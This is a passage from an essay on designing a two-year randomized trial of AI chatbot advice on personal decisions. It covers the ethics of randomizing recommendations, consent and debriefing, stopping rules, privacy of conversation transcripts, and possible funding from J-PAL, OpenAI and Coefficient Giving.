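The most efficient trial would tell the chatbot to urge a randomly chosen half of participants to resign and the other half to stay. This would change more decisions than offering a website or a chat, so the trial would need fewer people. But participants would believe that the adviser had considered their circumstances, when its recommendation had been chosen at random. Levitt's participants at least knew they were tossing a coin. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how serious people's problems were or how much was at stake in the advice, and wrote that doing so would be "ethically very challenging".

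Randomizing an offer is easier to defend because nobody yet knows whether the AI adviser is better than the decision aid, and people in both groups could seek other help and ignore what they read. Comparing two styles of advice is also reasonable if competent advisers disagree about which is better. Giving some people advice that the researchers already believed to be worse would be unreasonable.

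People should know before they join that chance will decide which kind of help they get. After five days, Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which group they had been in and let them ask for their data to be deleted. In a two-year trial, a full explanation in the first week could influence later answers, but waiting until the end would leave people uninformed throughout. A compromise is to describe both kinds of help at the start and withhold only the researchers' predictions.

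An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if it finds serious harm, such as suicide attempts or people losing their homes. It should not stop the trial merely because average happiness has fallen, since a good change can start badly, as Ruth's did.

Long follow-up also requires researchers to keep information that people may later wish they had not shared. A transcript in which a 41-year-old bookkeeper complains about her manager could identify her even without her name. Researchers can store names separately from answers, give an outside body the key that connects them, and send surveys only to private addresses. Deleting the transcripts would be safer, but then nobody could ask a later model the same questions. Researchers could ask participants for separate permission to keep them.

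Anthropic has let outside research groups analyze roughly 250,000 conversations each through a tool designed to protect privacy, with limits on the company's right to review their findings. Similar terms would make a long trial more credible, but the trial would also need a commitment to follow the people who had the conversations, which access alone does not provide.

### Who would pay for two years?

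If each survey cost $15, four surveys of 10,700 people would cost about $640,000, excluding staff. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025), a call for proposals from a research network that specialises in randomized trials, offers up to $200,000 for a full trial. Applicants expected to hear the outcome in May 2026, and funding must end by September 2027, so a two-year follow-up would not fit.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and attracted more than 1,000 applications. Individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). OpenAI asked for results such as datasets, tests of models and insights into how people describe distress, but did not ask for long follow-up. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a larger call from Coefficient Giving, which expected to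 spend $10 million to $30 million on research and other work on AI, health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries.

Researchers could also fund the trial in stages. J-PAL accepts proposals to continue studies that began with other funding, so one grant could cover the first six months and another the two-year survey. The researchers would need to ask participants at the start for permission to contact them again, even if the two-year survey had no funding yet.
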